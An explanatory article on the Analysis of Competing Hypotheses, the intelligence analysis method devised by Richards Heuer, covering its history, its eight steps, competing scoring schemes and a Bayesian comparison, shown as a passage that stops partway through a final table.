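# How the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses works and how well it has done in tests

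## What the method is for and why agencies adopted it

The Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) is an eight-step procedure for deciding which of several rival explanations is most likely when the evidence is incomplete. Richards Heuer, an officer of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), devised it for intelligence analysts, who have to judge, for example, whether a government is preparing an attack or whether a defector is telling the truth. The analyst writes the possible explanations, or hypotheses, across the top of a table, lists the evidence down the side, and notes in each cell whether the evidence fits the hypothesis. An item that fits every hypothesis equally well doesn't help to choose between them, so the analyst sets it aside and concentrates on items that count against some hypotheses and not others. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks as most likely,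 even if a rival has more evidence in its favour. Intelligence agencies in several countries teach ACH or have taught it, although most experiments testing it found little or no benefit.

### The fault Heuer wanted to correct

In his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer argues that most analysts pick the answer they suspect is right and check whether the available information supports it. They stop if it does, and otherwise either dismiss the information as misleading or try another hypothesis in the same way. Decision analysts call this satisficing, which means taking the first answer that seems good enough. Heuer objected that an analyst can find plenty of support for almost any reasonable answer. The analyst then fails to notice that most of this support would also have turned up if a different explanation were true.

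He illustrated the point with a fever. A high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill, but it does little to identify the illness, because many illnesses cause fever. A doctor who suspected malaria and counted the fever as support for it would be making the analyst's mistake. The table is meant to help people avoid this mistake, since most cannot keep three to seven hypotheses in working memory while noting how each new item of evidence bears on all of them.

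Psychologists use a broader term for the habit, confirmation bias, which means favouring a hypothesis already held when seeking, reading or weighing evidence. Artner, Girven and Bruce's study for the research organisation RAND, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, lists it among the chief biases in intelligence work. The term covers habits that need not occur together. One analyst may request only the reports likely to support a favourite theory. Another may read everything but take an ambiguous report as support. A third may read the same report correctly but give it too little weight because it is unwelcome. A procedure might correct one of these habits without changing the others. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, call the notion "highly equivocal", and a result on confirmation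 bias is hard to interpret without knowing which habit the experimenters measured.

In *The Future of "Alternative Analysis"* (2007), a talk to a conference of intelligence officials, Heuer conceded that satisficing, or going with the first well-supported answer, saves time and is right most of the time. But he objected that it offers no protection against surprise, and gave the example of India's nuclear test of 1998. Shortly before the test, US agencies had concluded that there was no sign of one in the near term. They had assumed that they would see any preparations, as they had in 1995 and 1996, when American pressure made India call a test off. Heuer argued that an analyst using ACH would certainly have listed the hypothesis that India was preparing a test and hiding it, and would have found it very hard to refute. He may be right, but he chose the missing hypothesis after he knew the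 answer, and ACH does not guarantee that an analyst will think of the right one beforehand.

### Where the method came from

Heuer earned a philosophy degree in 1950, and the CIA recruited him the following year from graduate school at Berkeley. He spent 24 years in the directorate that runs secret operations before moving in 1975 to the one that writes assessments. Jack Davis, a CIA veteran who wrote the introduction to Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), says a master's degree and the case of Yuri Nosenko revived Heuer's student interest in how people know what is true. The degree introduced him to new methods from the social sciences. Nosenko was an officer of the KGB, the Soviet security service, who had defected to the United States.

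Some in American intelligence believed that Nosenko was a plant sent to spread disinformation, and a string of suspicious events seemed to support this. Heuer concluded that his colleagues had not tried hard enough to find other explanations for those events, according to Mandel and Tetlock's *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (2018). He later said that he had developed ACH for the analysis of deception. Analysts favoured deceit as an explanation in the Nosenko case but neglected it in the India case, so a general instruction to be more or less suspicious would have made one of the two analyses worse. This helps to show why he wanted analysts to look harder for alternatives.

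Heuer's 1999 book, which includes a chapter on ACH, collects and updates articles he wrote for internal CIA use between 1978 and 1986, many of them after he retired in 1979. In them he turned published experiments on faults in human judgment into advice for analysts. He did not run experiments to test whether ACH corrected those faults.

### From optional tool to official training

The CIA was teaching Heuer's ideas well before the failures that led to such methods becoming official policy. In the 1980s Robert Gates, then head of the agency's analysis, was pressing for better work, and officials drew on Heuer's articles when they set up new courses for him. Using the method remained a matter of personal preference. According to Davis's introduction to Heuer's book, some analysts followed all eight steps, but more borrowed parts of the method, especially using evidence to challenge the hypothesis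 they liked best.

This changed after the agencies failed to prevent the attacks of September 11, 2001, and misjudged Iraq's weapons programmes before the 2003 invasion. Official reviews followed, and reformers set out to remove bias from analysts' judgments. ACH was one of several existing procedures, which agencies call structured analytic techniques, for making an analyst's reasoning explicit. Artner and colleagues report that American agencies used these techniques more after the Iraq failure, partly because the techniques address the errors blamed for such failures. *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), from the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, records that the agency had built its foundation courses around them. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) described ACH as perhaps the best known of them. Britain made similar reforms,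 and its Ministry of Defence put ACH in a handbook.

Section 1017 of the US *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* tells the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US agencies, to make someone responsible for ensuring that the agencies conduct "alternative analysis" of their conclusions "as appropriate". Section 1019 provides for regular reviews of whether finished reports meet the standards of proper analytic tradecraft, and section 1020 provides for an official to whom analysts can bring complaints about bias or political pressure. None of the three sections mentions structured analytic techniques or ACH. Their wording is therefore weaker than the description in Mandel and colleagues and in Mandel and Tetlock, who both write that the Act "mandated" structured techniques.

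The stronger reading probably comes from the phrase "alternative analysis". In his 2007 talk, Heuer used it for a family of tools that includes ACH. Congress, however, explained it as "red-team analysis", which ordinarily means having a separate group attack a conclusion or argue the adversary's side, and which doesn't require an ACH matrix.

Intelligence Community Directive 203 places a firmer obligation on analysts. It contains the analytic standards that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence set in 2007 and revised in January 2015. Mandel and Tetlock quote its requirement that analysts use "reasoning techniques and practical mechanisms that reveal and mitigate bias". They take this to mean structured techniques, which is a fair guess at the intention, but the wording does not specify which techniques to use.

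Analysts were probably still learning ACH in 2025 and 2026, but the available evidence doesn't prove that any agency taught it in a course. A December 2022 law, printed in the U.S. Code under *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*, requires every US intelligence agency to train its analysts each year in the standards of Directive 203, which an agency can meet without using ACH. Congress amended that provision in December 2025. In June 2026 the CIA's website still offered *A Tradecraft Primer*, the US government's guide to structured techniques, which includes ACH.

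The 2009 edition of that guide said ACH "has proved to be a highly effective technique" for handling large amounts of data but, as Mandel and colleagues point out, cited no evidence for this. Heuer's chapter had also called the method "proven". ACH's advocates relied on an argument about how the method was designed. In a later book quoted by Artner and colleagues, Heuer and his co-author Pherson argued that a technique has "face validity" if it targets a known fault in human thinking and appears to succeed. That is a good reason to try a technique, but not enough to call it proven. When members of a professional association suggested in 2010 that someone test ACH, Heuer asked whether common sense was not enough. According to Mandel and Tetlock, he added that he would be inclined to ignore any test that did not exactly reproduce the way agencies use the method.

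### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Putting the fever example in numbers gives a standard for judging ACH. Suppose an analyst must say whether a country is about to attack its neighbour, and has records of 100 similar past crises. The figures here are invented.

| | Attack followed | No attack followed |
|---|---|---|
| All crises | 20 | 80 |
| Army went on alert | 18 | 72 |
| Field hospitals moved to the border | 12 | 8 |

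The base rate, or prior probability, is how probable a hypothesis is before the analyst considers the evidence in the case. For an attack it is 20 in 100, or 0.2. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The army went on alert before 18 of the 20 attacks, so the likelihood of an alert if an attack is coming is 0.9.

Now the army goes on alert. An analyst who already suspects an attack, and asks only whether an alert fits that suspicion, will find that it fits well. But the army also went on alert in 72 of the 80 crises that ended peacefully, again a rate of 0.9. Governments put forces on alert both when they mean to fight and when they hope to deter a fight, an ambiguity that the National Research Council uses as its own example. Of the 90 crises with an alert, 18 ended in attack, so the alert leaves the probability of an attack at 0.2.

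Field hospitals are another matter. They moved before 12 of the 20 attacks and in only 8 of the 80 other crises, which gives likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.1. Of the 20 crises in which hospitals moved, 12 ended in attack, so the probability of attack rises from 0.2 to 0.6. Bayes' theorem is the general rule behind this count. For a hypothesis H and evidence E:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

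Here P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, taking all the hypotheses into account. In the hospital example it is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.2, so the theorem gives 0.12 ÷ 0.2 = 0.6.

With two hypotheses, the calculation is easier in odds. The likelihood ratio is the likelihood of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its likelihood under the other. For the hospitals, it is 0.6 ÷ 0.1, or 6. The odds of attack were 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Multiplying them by 6 gives 6 to 4, which is again a probability of 0.6.

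ACH rests on diagnosticity, which is how far an item of evidence separates the hypotheses, measured by how much its probability differs between them. The alert has a likelihood ratio of one, so it has no diagnosticity. A high likelihood alone does not make evidence diagnostic. Before an attack, the analyst is more likely to see an alert than to see hospitals move, but only the hospital movement helps distinguish the hypotheses. Missing evidence can also be diagnostic. If the hospitals stay where they are, the probability of attack falls to 0.1, because hospitals stayed in place before 8 attacks and in 72 peaceful crises.

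The base rate matters as much as the evidence. If there had been 20 attacks in 1,000 crises instead of 100, the same movement of hospitals, with its likelihood ratio of 6, would put the probability of attack at about 0.11. The National Research Council objected that ACH ignores how plausible each hypothesis was at the start.

### Four things "effective" could mean

When an official manual calls ACH effective, the claim could refer to at least four possible improvements, and success with one is weak evidence of success with the others.

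ACH might reduce bias, which is the benefit Heuer had most in mind. An analyst who used to treat the alert as a sign of attack might fill in the matrix, see that the alert fits both hypotheses, and stop counting it. But reducing bias does not guarantee better answers. In the invented records, an analyst who predicted peace every time, whatever the evidence, would be biased but right in 80 crises out of 100.

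Greater accuracy means judgments closer to the truth. To measure it, an experimenter needs a question with a known answer or a problem whose correct probabilities follow from the information supplied. Mandel and colleagues complained that almost every published study of ACH before theirs had not measured accuracy. If the first plausible answer is usually right, as Heuer's concession about satisficing suggests, a method that helps only in the rare surprising case could be worth having and still barely raise average accuracy.

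A person's probabilities are coherent if they are consistent with one another and with the rules of probability. An analyst who gives attack a probability of 0.7 and no attack 0.5 is incoherent, because exactly one of the two must happen and so the probabilities should add up to 1. An analyst who answers 0.9 and 0.1 after seeing the hospitals move is coherent but still far from the correct probability of attack, which is 0.6.

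Finally, the matrix leaves a record that other people can check. Heuer recommended ACH for controversial questions partly for this reason, and in 2007 he reported that many CIA users liked it best as a way of finding out why they disagreed with colleagues. Two analysts who reach different conclusions from the same evidence can compare their matrices cell by cell to find where their ratings differ, which is useful even if neither becomes more accurate. Readers of the finished report may not see this reasoning, however. Artner and colleagues examined a small sample of American intelligence publications and found that the logic behind the techniques was not always clear in the text. An analyst can also easily fill in a matrix after making a decision, and the result may look no different from one that guided the decision.

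## Carrying out the eight steps

In 1993 the United States bombed the headquarters of Iraq's intelligence service, and American analysts had to judge whether Saddam Hussein would retaliate. Heuer uses the case in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* to show how the method works. His three hypotheses are that Iraq will not retaliate, that it will sponsor some minor terrorist actions, and that it is planning a major terrorist attack, perhaps on a CIA installation. He made up the evidence and the ratings, so the example is not a finding about Iraq.

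Heuer thought that with practice analysts could absorb the basic ideas into their normal thinking and reserve the full eight-step procedure for highly controversial issues.

### Step 1: List the hypotheses

The analyst first writes down the possible answers. Heuer recommends doing this in a group whose members have different backgrounds, since people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities. The group should collect every idea, however remote, before anyone judges how likely it is.

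There is no correct number of hypotheses. Heuer suggests listing more when the uncertainty is greater or when more depends on the answer, and grouping some together if there are more than seven. A long list is less likely to leave out the true hypothesis, but it takes more work and can lead to careless ratings. With 20 items of evidence, three hypotheses require 60 ratings and seven require 140.

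The analyst must also decide whether the hypotheses should be mutually exclusive and exhaustive, so that exactly one is true. In his chapter, Heuer asks only for all the reasonable alternatives. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) describes a later version, taught to British analysts, that requires all possible hypotheses and requires them to be mutually exclusive.

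Heuer's three hypotheses do not meet the stricter standard. Iraq could sponsor minor attacks while planning a major one, and it could retaliate without terrorism, for instance by firing on American aircraft. Rewording the second hypothesis as "Iraq will sponsor minor attacks and nothing larger" removes the overlap. Adding a fourth, "Iraq will retaliate in some other way", covers the remaining possibilities, but it is hard to say what evidence to expect if it is true, so the ratings in its column will mean little. The stricter standard is worth this trouble if the analyst intends to give probabilities, which must add up to 1. Even without probabilities, overlapping hypotheses cause confusion, since evidence for one may not count against another.

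Before moving on, the analyst may drop hypotheses that seem too improbable to be worth the time. Heuer warns against dropping one merely because it is unproven, meaning that no evidence supports it. A hypothesis is disproved only when positive evidence shows that it is wrong. Analysts who drop unproven hypotheses early stop looking for evidence that might support them.

His main example is deception. Iraq might be hiding its preparations for an attack, and if it hid them well, the analyst should not expect to find signs of them. Heuer would keep such a hypothesis until evidence disproves it, or at least until a systematic search has turned up nothing. He also advises analysts who are tempted to write "there is no evidence that" to ask whether they could realistically expect to see such evidence if the hypothesis were true. Analysts may also discover later that their list is too short, when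 a new report fits none of the hypotheses on it.

### Step 2: List the evidence

Heuer counts as evidence anything that affects the analyst's judgment, including assumptions about a government's intentions, goals or usual procedures. He includes assumptions because they often drive the conclusion, so leaving them out would hide the real reasoning. In the Iraq example, the most influential item is the assumption that Saddam could not accept the loss of face if he did nothing. But an assumption in a matrix looks just like an observation, so it helps to label the assumptions. Dhami and colleagues also told their analysts to record the assumptions behind each rating in an extra column of the response sheet.

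Missing evidence belongs on the list too. For each hypothesis, the analyst asks what should be visible if it were true. Heuer gives four reasons an expected sign might be absent: the event has not happened, it is not normally observable, someone is concealing it, or nobody has looked. For example, a lack of reports of Iraqi agents watching CIA buildings counts against a major attack only if American services were looking for such agents and would probably have noticed them.

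The analyst then has to decide what counts as one item. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) point out that ACH offers no guidance on how to divide up evidence or how to treat items that are not independent. How the analyst divides the evidence can change the result. For example, Heuer lists an increase in the frequency or length of radio broadcasts for Iraqi agents as one item. An analyst who gave frequency and length separate rows could count the same activity twice against the hypothesis that Iraq will not retaliate.

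Valtorta, Huhns and colleagues (2005), in *Extending Heuer’s Analysis of Competing Hypotheses Method to Support Complex Decision Analysis*, translated an ACH matrix into a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probabilities of events depend on one another. They found that the matrix cannot represent a direct connection between two items of evidence, which they consider particularly serious for rumours and deception. One false rumour can reach an analyst through five people, and a hostile service can plant the same lie with several sources.

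Analysts can guard against this by tracing each report to its origin before giving it a row. The list probably needs more work if two rows have the same origin, or if a colleague defends a conclusion with a reason that isn't on it.

### Step 3: Fill in the matrix

The analyst now draws up the matrix and marks each cell. Three rows from Heuer's example show how this works. A plus means the evidence is consistent with the hypothesis, a minus that it is inconsistent, and a double minus that it is a very strong argument against it.

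| Evidence | No retaliation | Minor attacks | Major attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saddam's public statement about retaliation | + | + | + |
| Longer or more frequent radio broadcasts for Iraqi agents | − | + | + |
| Assumption that Saddam could not accept the loss of face if he did nothing | −− | + | + |

The first row, Saddam's statement, does not separate the hypotheses. Heuer gave it no credence because Saddam might promise not to retaliate and then do so, or threaten to retaliate and then hold back. The broadcasts are more likely to increase if Iraq is planning something, so they count against "no retaliation". The assumption about loss of face counts against that hypothesis more heavily. None of the three rows helps to decide between minor attacks and a major one.

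Heuer calls this perhaps the most important step, and the one analysts are most likely to misunderstand. They should work across the rows, rating one item against every hypothesis before moving to the next. An analyst who worked down the "major attack" column would find three pluses and might think the case for a major attack was strong. Working across the rows, they would see that each plus is matched by an equal plus for minor attacks.

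Heuer also accepts letters or short notes as marks, but what the marks mean matters more than their form. As Karvetski and Mandel observe, ACH doesn't define "consistent", and analysts could take it in at least three ways. They might ask how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, how probable the hypothesis is given the evidence, or whether the two seem to match. The first two can give very different answers. For example, agent broadcasts would probably increase if Iraq were planning a major attack, but a major attack could still be improbable after they had increased.

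Heuer's chapter includes an optional refinement that settles this. For each cell, the analyst can estimate how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and enter that probability instead of a mark. This probability is the likelihood, which is the first meaning. Using it also preserves information that marks can lose. If an item has a likelihood of 0.9 under one hypothesis and 0.5 under another, an analyst might reasonably put a plus in both cells, and the row would then look useless even though it favours the first hypothesis. However, simple marks are quick, and analysts may have no good basis for choosing 0.5 over 0.6.

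Heuer also suggests two optional scales. One rates the importance of each item. The other, useful when deception is a real possibility, rates how easily someone could conceal or fake the item, or how much an adversary would gain by doing so.

A common mistake at this step is to put a minus where the evidence is irrelevant. Valtorta and colleagues do this several times in an invented example about whether terrorists will attack oil facilities around Abadan in Iran. The hypothesis that they will not attack has a minus in all seven rows. One row gives the output of a refinery in another city, and another is a general observation that terrorists prefer targets near a road. Both would be just as true if nobody were planning an attack. Ranking the hypotheses by counting minuses would put "no attack" last, partly because of irrelevant facts. A column full of minuses is a reason to check whether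 each item counts against the hypothesis or just fails to support it.

### Step 4: Refine the matrix

The analyst next removes evidence that does not separate the hypotheses, which in the Iraq example is Saddam's statement. If his earlier statements had been a good guide to his actions, the row would be informative and should stay.

Deleting a row of identical marks cannot change the ranking, because the row adds the same amount to every total. It lets the analyst concentrate on the few items that matter. Heuer advises keeping the deleted items in a separate list. If the analyst later adds a hypothesis, such as that Iraq is making reassuring statements to cover an attack, the deleted statement may become informative.

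Weak evidence is harder to handle. In the version that Dhami and colleagues describe, analysts exclude items that are "insufficiently diagnostic" as well as those with no diagnostic value. This keeps the matrix short, but weak items can add up. Three independent items that each favour a hypothesis by a likelihood ratio of 1.5 together favour it by about 3.4. An analyst who deleted them one at a time would lose useful evidence.

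Analysts can check their deletions by putting the rows back and ranking the hypotheses again. If the order changes, at least one of the deleted rows was informative.

A row with a minus under every hypothesis is worth rechecking before the analyst deletes it. The item may be irrelevant, like the remark about roads in the Abadan example, which has a minus in all five columns. But if it is a reliable observation that none of the hypotheses can explain, the true explanation is probably missing from the matrix.

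At this point, Heuer also has the analyst reconsider the hypotheses, asking whether to add or divide any, and whether to merge two if little or no evidence separates them. Based on the three rows above, an analyst could merge minor and major attacks into one hypothesis of retaliation, which would make the matrix simpler and more accurate about what the evidence can show. But officials deciding how heavily to guard CIA buildings need to know which kind of attack to expect, so it would be better to keep both hypotheses and look for evidence that separates them.

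### Step 5: Rank the hypotheses

After working across the rows, the analyst reads down the columns and looks for reasons to reject each hypothesis. The hypothesis with the fewest minuses is probably the most likely. Heuer gives the pluses much less weight because supporting evidence is easy to find, while a single contradictory item may be enough to reject a hypothesis. Most of the trained analysts Dhami and colleagues studied also counted the consistent evidence.

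Heuer treats the count as a rough guide, because some evidence matters more than other evidence and a mark cannot capture every degree of inconsistency. He tells the analyst, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision". If the ranking seems wrong, he takes this to mean the analyst has left out something important and should add it.

This is sensible advice, but it makes cheating easy. An analyst who dislikes the ranking can keep adding considerations until their preferred hypothesis wins, and the finished matrix will still look like careful work. Keeping a dated copy of the first complete version makes this easier to spot. A new row with a reason behind it may be a real improvement, but changing old marks after seeing the totals, without new information, suggests that the analyst was working towards a chosen conclusion.

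### Four ways to score the matrix

Later users of ACH developed Heuer's rough count into several methods of calculation, which differ enough to change the answer.

In the version that Dhami and colleagues describe, analysts give each cell one of five ratings, scored from −2 to +2: highly inconsistent, inconsistent, not applicable, consistent or highly consistent. Only the negative ratings count, and their sum is the inconsistency score. Analysts can also adjust for the credibility of the evidence. An "inconsistent" rating normally counts as 1 point against the hypothesis, but this falls to 0.7 if the evidence has low credibility and rises to 1.4 if it has high credibility. A "highly inconsistent" rating normally counts as 2 points, with 1.4 for low credibility and 2.8 for high.

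Analysts often carry out ACH with software from the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), which weights the ratings by both credibility and relevance. For their experiment, Karvetski and Mandel used a set of weights chosen to represent the software's method. A "very inconsistent" rating scores as follows:

| | High relevance | Medium relevance | Low relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| High credibility | −4 | −3 | −2 |
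| Medium credibility | −3 | −2 | −1.5 |
| Low credibility | −2 | −1.5 | −1 |

An "inconsistent" rating scores half as much, and the other three ratings score zero. In their worked example, the user has to decide whether a graffiti suspect is a gang member or a street artist. A background check and an unreliable informant both point to a street artist, but a highly reliable informant says the suspect is in a gang. The user rates the background check medium on both scales and very inconsistent with "gang member", which scores −2. The unreliable informant's report is low on both scales and inconsistent with "gang member", which scores −0.5. The reliable informant's report is high on both scales and very inconsistent with "street artist", which scores −4. The totals are −2.5 for gang member and −4 for street artist, so gang member ranks as more likely.

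These weights never fall to zero, so enough rumours can outweigh a reliable document. Four reports of low credibility and low relevance, each very inconsistent with a hypothesis, count as much against it as one excellent report.

The fourth version comes from *Quick Wins for Busy Analysts*, a 2013 handbook from the UK Ministry of Defence. According to Dhami and colleagues, it tells analysts to ask how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, the question Heuer had suggested as a refinement. Analysts score each answer from 0 to 4 and add up the scores for each hypothesis. A score of 0 means a likelihood below 10 percent, 1 means 10 to 25 percent, and 4 means more than 75 percent. Dhami and colleagues list 2 as 50 to 75 percent and leave out both the score of 3 and the range from 25 to 50 percent. Presumably 2 should cover 25 to 50 percent and 3 should cover 50 to 75 percent.

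The next table applies all four versions to the three rows on Iraq. Two of the versions need extra values, which are invented here. For the software version, the broadcasts have high credibility and relevance, and the assumption about loss of face has low credibility but high relevance. For the UK version, each plus stands for a likelihood of 80 percent, the single minus for 20 percent and the double minus for 5 percent.

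| Version | What the analyst adds up | Which hypothesis leads | No retaliation | Minor attacks | Major attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuer's marks | Minuses, as a rough guide | Fewest minuses | 3 minuses | 0 | 0 |
| Five-point scale, unweighted | Negative ratings only | Total nearest zero | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Software weights | Weighted negative ratings | Total nearest zero | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| UK defence handbook | All the likelihood scores | Highest total | 5 | 12 | 12 |

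All four put "no retaliation" last and leave the other two tied, but for different reasons. The five-point scale counts the assumption twice as much as the broadcasts, while the software weights count them equally, at −2 each, because nobody has observed how Saddam feels about losing face.

With other evidence, the versions can favor different hypotheses. For example, one hypothesis might make nine items very likely and a tenth very unlikely, while a vaguer rival gives every item a likelihood of about 40 percent. On the presumed UK scale, the first scores 36 and the rival 20, so the first leads. If the analyst rates all ten items as neutral for the rival, the five-point scale gives the first −2 and the rival 0, so the rival leads. Bayes' theorem requires multiplying the likelihoods and accounting for base rates, which none of the four versions does.

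An analyst should therefore choose a version before filling in the matrix and name it in the report. The ranking is not yet reliable if a colleague can't reproduce the totals from the ratings, or if switching versions changes the leading hypothesis.

### Step 6: Test what the conclusion depends on

The analyst now goes back to the few items that decided the ranking and asks what would happen if they were wrong. Heuer suggests looking for other interpretations, checking whether the evidence is incomplete, and consulting the original sources where the analyst has relied on someone else's account.

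A matrix makes this easy. On the five-point scale, "no retaliation" scores −3. Without the assumption about loss of face, it scores −1 and still ranks last, but only because of the radio broadcasts. If the broadcasts also had some other cause, such as a routine exercise, all three hypotheses would score zero. The case for expecting retaliation therefore depends on one guess about Saddam's pride and one ambiguous observation. Removing items one at a time would not have revealed this, because either one is enough to keep "no retaliation" in last place, so it helps to remove them in pairs as well.

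Here the analyst also considers whether an adversary planted the evidence. Heuer has the analyst ask whether the foreign authorities know about the source, whether they could have manipulated the information, what motive, opportunity and means they would have, and what they would lose and gain by the deception. If Iraq knew that the Americans were monitoring its broadcasts, it could have increased them as an easy way to look threatening. In that case, the analyst would expect more broadcasts even if Iraq had no intention of retaliating, and should remove the minus from that row.

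Iraq could also deceive in the opposite direction, by keeping its agents quiet while it prepared an attack. The analyst would expect different evidence from each kind of deception, so each needs its own hypothesis. A single column headed "Iraq is deceiving us" would be consistent with either a rise or a fall in broadcasts.

Following Heuer's advice on deception too faithfully is risky, because a hypothesis that explains away every contrary report will collect very few minuses and rank near the top under his rule. The suspicions about Nosenko, which Heuer himself thought others had accepted too easily, show how attractive such explanations can be. The analyst can address this by making the hypothesis specific. For example, bluffing by radio requires Iraq to know that someone is listening, so evidence that it did not know would count against the bluff. If the analyst cannot name anything that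 would count against a deception hypothesis, its low inconsistency score is no reason to believe it.

The usual sign of a failed sensitivity test is that the analyst reports a firm conclusion but can't say which item would overturn it.

### Step 7: Report all the hypotheses

Heuer wants the report to give the relative likelihood of every hypothesis and explain why the analyst rejected the less likely ones. Officials may need a fallback plan in case one of those turns out to be true. He notes that "probably true" could mean anything from a 55 to an 85 percent chance, which leaves a 15 to 45 percent chance that the judgment is wrong. An official would want to know which end of that range the analyst meant.

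Analysts may be reluctant to discuss the alternatives because doing so makes a report longer and its main argument less persuasive, and a reader may seize on a rejected hypothesis. Heuer acknowledges these worries but still thinks the discussion is necessary. His method works by elimination, so a reader cannot judge the result without knowing which hypotheses the analyst eliminated and why.

The inconsistency scores are not enough for this purpose. A hypothesis that scores −3 ranks below one that scores 0, but the scores don't show whether its probability is 30 percent or 3 percent. The analyst has to estimate the probabilities separately and explain them. For the three rows from the Iraq example, a fair report would say that some retaliation looks more likely than none, that this judgment depends on an assumption about Saddam and on broadcasts with other possible causes, and that the evidence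 does not show whether an attack would be minor or major.

Heuer says that analysts who use ACH commonly become less confident in their first answer and give more credit to the alternatives, but he gives no measurements. Lower confidence is an improvement only if the analyst was overconfident before.

A report has failed at this step if a reader comes away knowing the preferred answer and nothing about its nearest rival.

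### Step 8: Say what to watch for

Finally, the analyst lists future events that would suggest a significant change in the probabilities. Heuer wants this list written in advance because people find it easy to explain away an unwelcome development afterwards. The response sheet in the trial by Dhami and colleagues called for one list of events or information that would support the conclusion and another of those that would count against it or suggest that the situation had changed.

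A useful indicator, like a useful row in the matrix, has to separate the hypotheses. More hostile speeches from Baghdad would be a poor choice, since Saddam might make them whether or not he meant to act. Iraqi agents photographing the entrances of a CIA building would be much better, because this is more likely before a major attack than before minor ones or none. It also bears on the question that the three rows left open. The best indicators appear early enough for someone to act on them.

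Signs of no retaliation are harder to choose, because the analyst is waiting for something not to happen. It helps to set a date, as in "No Iraqi attack within six months," which events can contradict, because a statement like "Iraq continues to show restraint" has no deadline by which to judge it. The analyst should also choose events that the agency can observe, or a lack of reports will seem reassuring even when the agency had no way to detect those events.

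If every event on the list would either confirm the conclusion or probably happen whichever hypothesis were true, nothing on the list would prompt the analyst to change their mind.

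## Comparing the matrix score with Bayes' theorem

Scoring a matrix without Bayes' theorem would do little harm if the score still ranked the hypotheses correctly. A simple way to check is to analyze one case with both methods. Mandel and colleagues published a suitable case from an experiment with UK intelligence analysts, which supplies enough information to calculate the correct probabilities.

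### Four tribes and twelve clues

The fictional region of Zuma has four tribes. The Acanda make up 5 percent of the population, the Bango 20 percent, the Conda 30 percent and the Dengo 45 percent. A government has captured a randomly chosen man from the region and given him a truth serum, so his answers about himself are accurate. The analyst must judge his tribe from which of twelve features he has and how common each is in each tribe.

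The table gives the likelihood of each observation for each tribe. Where the man lacks a feature, the likelihood is the share of the tribe that also lacks it. For example, 90 percent of the Acanda practise a religion and he does not, so the likelihood is 0.10. Where a row names two observations, the figure applies to each.

| Observation | Acanda | Bango | Conda | Dengo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is under 40; does not practise a religion | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
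| Uses social media; is not from a large family | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Speaks Zebin; was not educated to age 16 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Has a job; does not have high social status | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Speaks Zimban | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Has no political affiliation | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Wears traditional clothing; does not have fair skin | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

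Mandel and colleagues assume that the features are independent within each tribe. Knowing that a Conda man is under 40, for instance, doesn't change the probability that he speaks Zebin. The likelihood of all twelve observations together is therefore the product of their separate likelihoods. For the Conda it is 0.9² × 0.25² × 0.5² × 0.1² × 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.6², or about 8.54 in a million. This is small because any exact combination of twelve features is rare, but only its size relative to the other tribes' likelihoods matters. Multiplying the Conda likelihood by the base rate of 0.30 gives 2.56 in a million. Dividing that by the sum of the corresponding figures for all four tribes gives a 46 percent probability for the Conda.

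The ACH scores are calculated here and are not part of the published study. ACH has no rule for turning likelihoods into ratings, so the calculation needs cut-offs. A likelihood of 0.10 or less scores −2, one from 0.25 to 0.40 scores −1, and one of 0.50 or more scores zero. The Conda column has two likelihoods of 0.10, for having a job and lacking high status, which lower the score by 4 points. It also has three of 0.25, for social media, family size and politics, which lower the score by another 3.

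| | Acanda | Bango | Conda | Dengo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the likelihoods, in millionths | 9.27 | 4.12 | 8.54 | 3.80 |
| Product times base rate, in millionths | 0.46 | 0.82 | 2.56 | 1.71 |
| Probability by Bayes' theorem | 8% | 15% | 46% | 31% |
| Probability if the base rates were equal | 36% | 16% | 33% | 15% |
| ACH inconsistency score | −7 | −7 | −7 | −9 |
| ACH score if 0.40 counts as neutral | −7 | −7 | −7 | −7 |

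With the first set of cut-offs, ACH leaves three tribes tied and ranks the second most likely tribe last. If the analyst treats 0.40 as neutral, which is just as reasonable, all four tie. Adjusting for credibility doesn't change the rankings, because the truth serum makes every item equally credible, so the adjustment multiplies every score by the same amount.

This is an unusually hard case for ACH because each tribe has two likelihoods of 0.10 and three of 0.25, so the strongest contrary evidence cancels out. The table is a single invented example of how the scoring rule can go wrong, so it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

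### A score that matches Bayes' theorem exactly

ACH does not go wrong because it adds. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so an analyst can get Bayes' theorem from a matrix by choosing the right points. A logarithm to base 2 counts halvings. The probability 0.5 is one halving of 1, so it scores −1, and 0.25 scores −2. The total for a hypothesis H with evidence E₁ to E₁₂ is:

score(H) = log₂ P(H) + log₂ P(E₁ given H) + … + log₂ P(E₁₂ given H)

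A sum of logarithms equals the logarithm of the product, so this score is the logarithm of the product of the base rate and all the likelihoods. Raising 2 to the power of the score gives that product. Dividing it by the sum of the products for all four tribes gives the tribe's probability under Bayes' theorem.

| | Acanda | Bango | Conda | Dengo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the base rate | −4.322 | −2.322 | −1.737 | −1.152 |
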